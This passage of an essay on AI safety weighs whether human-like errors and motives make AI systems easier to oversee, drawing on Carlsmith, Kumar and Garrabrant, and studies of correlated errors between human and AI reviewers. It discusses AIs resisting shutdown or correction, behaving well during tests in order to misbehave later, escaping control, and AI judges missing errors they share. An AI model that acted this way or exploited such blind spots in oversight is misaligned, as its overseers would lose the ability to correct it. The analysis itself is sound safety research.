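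### Where the comparison with classifiers is weak

Image classifiers sometimes fail on unfamiliar pictures. Some did badly on ImageNet-A, though it consists of photographs that tend to fool models. But Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?* that an advanced AI would face mostly hard cases. They think practically every choice becomes extreme for a superintelligence, because it has options that nobody has had before.

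Carlsmith calls this plausible but avoidable. Developers could make an AI more capable only while it has no opportunity to do serious harm, test it thoroughly at that level, and then give it more freedom without changing it. In the talk, Carlsmith compares the AI to a computer emulation of a human brain, whose makers should get to know it well before putting it to work and should not give it an intelligence-enhancing drug at the same time. An audience member objected that a company in a race might have two months to replace its AI with one of an entirely new design. Carlsmith agreed that a new design would be a good reason to worry that the old safety methods would stop working.

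Another audience member raised what may be the strongest objection. Unlike a classifier, which labels whatever picture it receives, an AI with a goal searches for actions that achieve it. If its rule against lying has gaps, the search will tend to find them. For example, an AI that has to win a contract without lying to the client could have another program tell the lie, or arrange for the client to see a misleading report. A small difference between honesty and schmonesty could therefore matter a great deal in such a system.

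Carlsmith accepts that this is a real problem, but answers that a rule can work as a filter. Honest people reject lies and then choose among the remaining options on other grounds, without looking for the most honest action. A concept used this way is less likely to fail than one the AI tries to maximise, just as recognising a cat is easier than designing the most cat-like image. This helps, but the AI's other goals still give it a reason to look for a way around the rule. Nobody has shown that such rules are robust enough, though Carlsmith says they also haven't been shown to be as fragile as values are supposed to be.

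Carlsmith says that AIs that could destroy the world must also meet a radically higher standard of reliability. A classifier that gets 999 out of 1,000 pictures right is excellent, but an AI that took one of 1,000 chances to escape control would not be safe.

Carlsmith also concedes that strange motives are harder to predict. People could be more confident about what an AI would do in a new case if they knew it applied the concept of honesty as they do. Strange motives could also lead an AI to behave well during tests to get a chance to misbehave later, which would make the tests useless. When Carlsmith wrote, he had seen reports of AIs deceiving people and resisting shutdown, but mostly for reasons people could follow, such as finishing a task. None of the AIs had concluded that it was alien and had no use for a world that humans would value. Even so, he calls it extremely dangerous to rely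 on strange, smarter-than-human AIs to turn down power, and he wants earlier AIs to help researchers find an alternative.

Carlsmith's reply succeeds against the claim that strangeness alone makes disaster nearly certain. It still leaves human-likeness some value as one possible source of confidence about how an AI will act, along with testing and limits on what the AI can do.

### What a human-like AI might resent

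Developers want to be able to shut an AI down or change its values if something goes wrong. Researchers call an AI that permits this corrigible. People are a poor model for corrigibility. Carlsmith writes that humans "don't actually let you shut them down", and that they don't like brainwashing either. An AI that resembled people in this respect would resist the corrections that developers rely on when their other precautions fail.

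An AI assistant's situation would also be appalling for a person. Companies copy the assistant, test it in fake situations, put it to work without pay and retrain it when they dislike its behaviour. Carlsmith notes that some of the safety measures people might want for AIs would be unethical if applied to humans, and that a human-like character might react to them as a person would. Marks and colleagues proposed searching inside models for familiar traits, including resentment. An AI with no feelings about its own survival would be less human-like than one that feared death, but it would probably be easier to correct.

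People, however, mostly live alongside others whose values differ from theirs without trying to take over the world. A human-like model might therefore have ordinary decency as well as the resistance to shutdown. But nearly everyone we know of has lived among people of similar strength who could punish them, so their good behaviour is weaker evidence about what a human-like AI would do if nobody could stop it.

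Carlsmith describes a possible compromise, an AI that acts as a conscientious objector. It would refuse to take part in something it considered wrong, but would not sabotage its developer's efforts to retrain it. Many people have refused orders on principle, but far fewer would let someone change their principles without resisting. Developers therefore could not rely on human examples to produce this character and would have to build it deliberately.

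### Fast or hard to understand

The two kinds of danger lead to a dilemma about any AI that can do nearly everything people can. Either it gets its abilities from much the same underlying processes as people do, or it doesn't.

If it does, it might advance very fast, because software can change in ways that a brain can't. Developers could copy one brilliant researcher's way of thinking thousands of times, let each copy consider many more ideas at once, and have the copies share every discovery immediately. A digital researcher could also keep working on problems that take a lifetime to study, which human scientists die before learning much from. People who understood the first version well might have little time to understand its successors.

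An AI that gets its abilities differently from humans is hard to understand. People understand one another partly by using their own minds as a guide. You know what someone reaching for a coffee cup is about to do because a coffee cup means much the same to you. With a less human-like AI, people would have to rely on how it had behaved before, and those patterns might not hold when it faced new problems.

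Much of the first half applies to any AI, since developers can copy a strange program as easily as a human-like one. But it does show that human-likeness would not slow progress to a manageable pace. The second half depends on how much people need to understand. If Carlsmith is right, they could reliably predict that an AI will reject dangerous actions without understanding everything it thinks.

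A developer can't tell from a score for human-like errors which half of the dilemma they face, because that depends on the processes behind the AI's abilities.

### What a system knows about people

An AI can also be dangerous because of what it knows about people, whether or not it is like them. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant urge caution about systems that learn "human models" by predicting human preferences or imitating human thought. An AI can have such a model without being human-like, just as an actress can know how a drunk behaves without being one.

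Kumar and Garrabrant worry mainly that people will find it harder to check the work of an AI that has learned about people. Suppose an AI designs a transit network for a new city, and the planners like the result. If the AI knows only about transport, their approval is good evidence that the design works. If it has also learned what planners approve of, it may have produced a design that looks better than it is. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exams instead of the subject, which makes a high score weaker evidence of what the student knows.

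Knowledge of people could also make other faults worse. Kumar and Garrabrant consider a programming mistake that reverses an AI's goal. If the goal was to solve puzzles, the AI would mostly be useless, but if it was to do what people want, the result could be horrific. An AI that understands people well can also more easily predict their mistakes and manipulate them. If it cares about human values, someone could control it by threatening those values. And if it simulates people in enough detail, the simulations might be able to suffer.

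Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that avoiding human models is difficult. A system that knew nothing about people would struggle to design a transit network for them. To make sense of vague instructions, a system must be able to work out what the speaker probably meant. Kumar and Garrabrant offer their arguments as reasons for more research on systems without human models, but do not consider the arguments decisive.

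It is too late to keep this knowledge out of language models. Kumar and Garrabrant contrast AI trained on human text and video, which is likely to learn about people, with AI trained in computer-generated worlds. But their point about independent checks still applies, and it extends beyond what a model knows to how it fails.

### Errors that the reviewer shares

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and a reviewer checks them all. If the reviewer misses 10% of the errors, 10 get through.

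Now suppose a more human-like model also makes 100 errors, but 60 of them are ones the reviewer is prone to make. The reviewer misses 70% of those, which is 42, and 10% of the other 40, which is 4, so 46 errors get through. More than four times as many errors reach the people who rely on the answers, even though the models are equally accurate and the reviewer is just as careful.

These numbers are invented, but experiments support the principle behind them. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) had 145 people and five kinds of image classifier label 1,200 pictures of things such as bears, boats and ovens, under four levels of visual distortion. The people also said how confident they were. The researchers then used a statistical model to combine the judgements of two people, two classifiers, or one of each.

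Human and machine confidence had a correlation of about 0.4. For two people it was about 0.7, and for two classifiers it was between 0.65 and 0.75. If both members of a pair are equally good, the strength of their combined judgement is

r = (a/σ) × √(2/(1 + ρ))

Here a is how strongly each judge's scores favour the correct label, σ is how much the scores vary, and ρ is the correlation between the two judges' scores. A higher r means greater accuracy. When ρ is 1, the second judge adds nothing. When ρ is 0.7, the second judge raises r by about 8%, and when ρ is 0.4, by about 20%. Someone seeking a second opinion may therefore do better with a machine than with another person, even if the machine is somewhat less accurate.

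Steyvers and colleagues conclude that good AI advice should be "as independent as possible from human judgment". They point out that this conflicts with the aim of building models that process information as people do. But in their study, pairing a person with a classifier beat the other pairings only when the two were about equally accurate. A computer also combined their judgements, whereas a person who sees the machine's answer first may simply agree with it.

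*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found a similar benefit with language models. Neuroscientists and three versions of Llama 2 read two summaries of the same study, one real and one with altered results, and had to pick the real one. The models did slightly better than the neuroscientists, but adding a human still improved every team of models. A model also did better paired with a human than with another model.

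The benefit of adding a human depended on people and models finding different items hard, and on both tending to be right when they were confident. When Yáñez and colleagues ignored confidence, adding a human no longer always helped. They also expect the benefit to shrink as models outperform people by wider margins, since a model that makes no mistakes doesn't need a human's help. Llama 2 is now an old model, so the benefit may already have shrunk on many tasks.

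### When the reviewer is another model

People can't check everything that models produce, so developers increasingly use one model to judge another. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, examined whether these judges share the errors of the models they check. They adapted error consistency so that two models agree only if they choose the same option. Their measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option:

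observed agreement = the average over all questions of Σ p₁(option) × p₂(option)

If two models each give answer A a 50% probability and answer B a 50% probability, their agreement on that question is 0.25 + 0.25, or 0.5. The measure then corrects for chance agreement, as Cohen's kappa does.

Nine models graded other models' written answers to difficult exam questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B had been more accurate, answering 51% correctly compared with 41% for Qwen2.5-7B.

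Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes. They compared each model only with others of similar accuracy from different developers, so the trend did not come from companies copying their own models. It was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. If the trend has continued, replacing one AI judge with another will catch fewer additional errors than we might expect from the number of available models.

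The study shows correlations. It measures similarity on multiple-choice questions, so the risk in open-ended work could be larger or smaller. It also compares models with one another, not with people. But LeGris and colleagues found that models' failures on puzzles tended to overlap much more with other models' failures than with people's. A human reviewer may therefore catch some errors that an AI judge would miss. Training every model to err as people do would reduce that advantage and could also make the models' errors more alike.

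### Is familiarity worth the cost?

Familiar errors may be easier to foresee and explain but harder to notice, and in the invented example the benefit would have to be large to make up for that. Suppose reviewers knew which kinds of answer to distrust, and so missed 35% of familiar errors instead of 70%. They would still miss 25 of the human-like model's errors, compared with 10 of the stranger model's. Without that improvement, the human-like model would have to make only about 22 errors in total, instead of 100, to do as well. The stranger model could still turn out to be less safe if strange errors did more harm, or if reviewers missed more of them than the example assumes.

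Familiar errors have a clearer advantage when the check doesn't depend on the reviewer's judgement. Counting surgical instruments works even if everyone feels sure that nothing is missing. Safeguards like this one could also catch the mistakes of a model that erred in the same ways as people. When the only check is someone reading the answer and deciding whether it seems right, a model with different weaknesses from the reader's may be safer.
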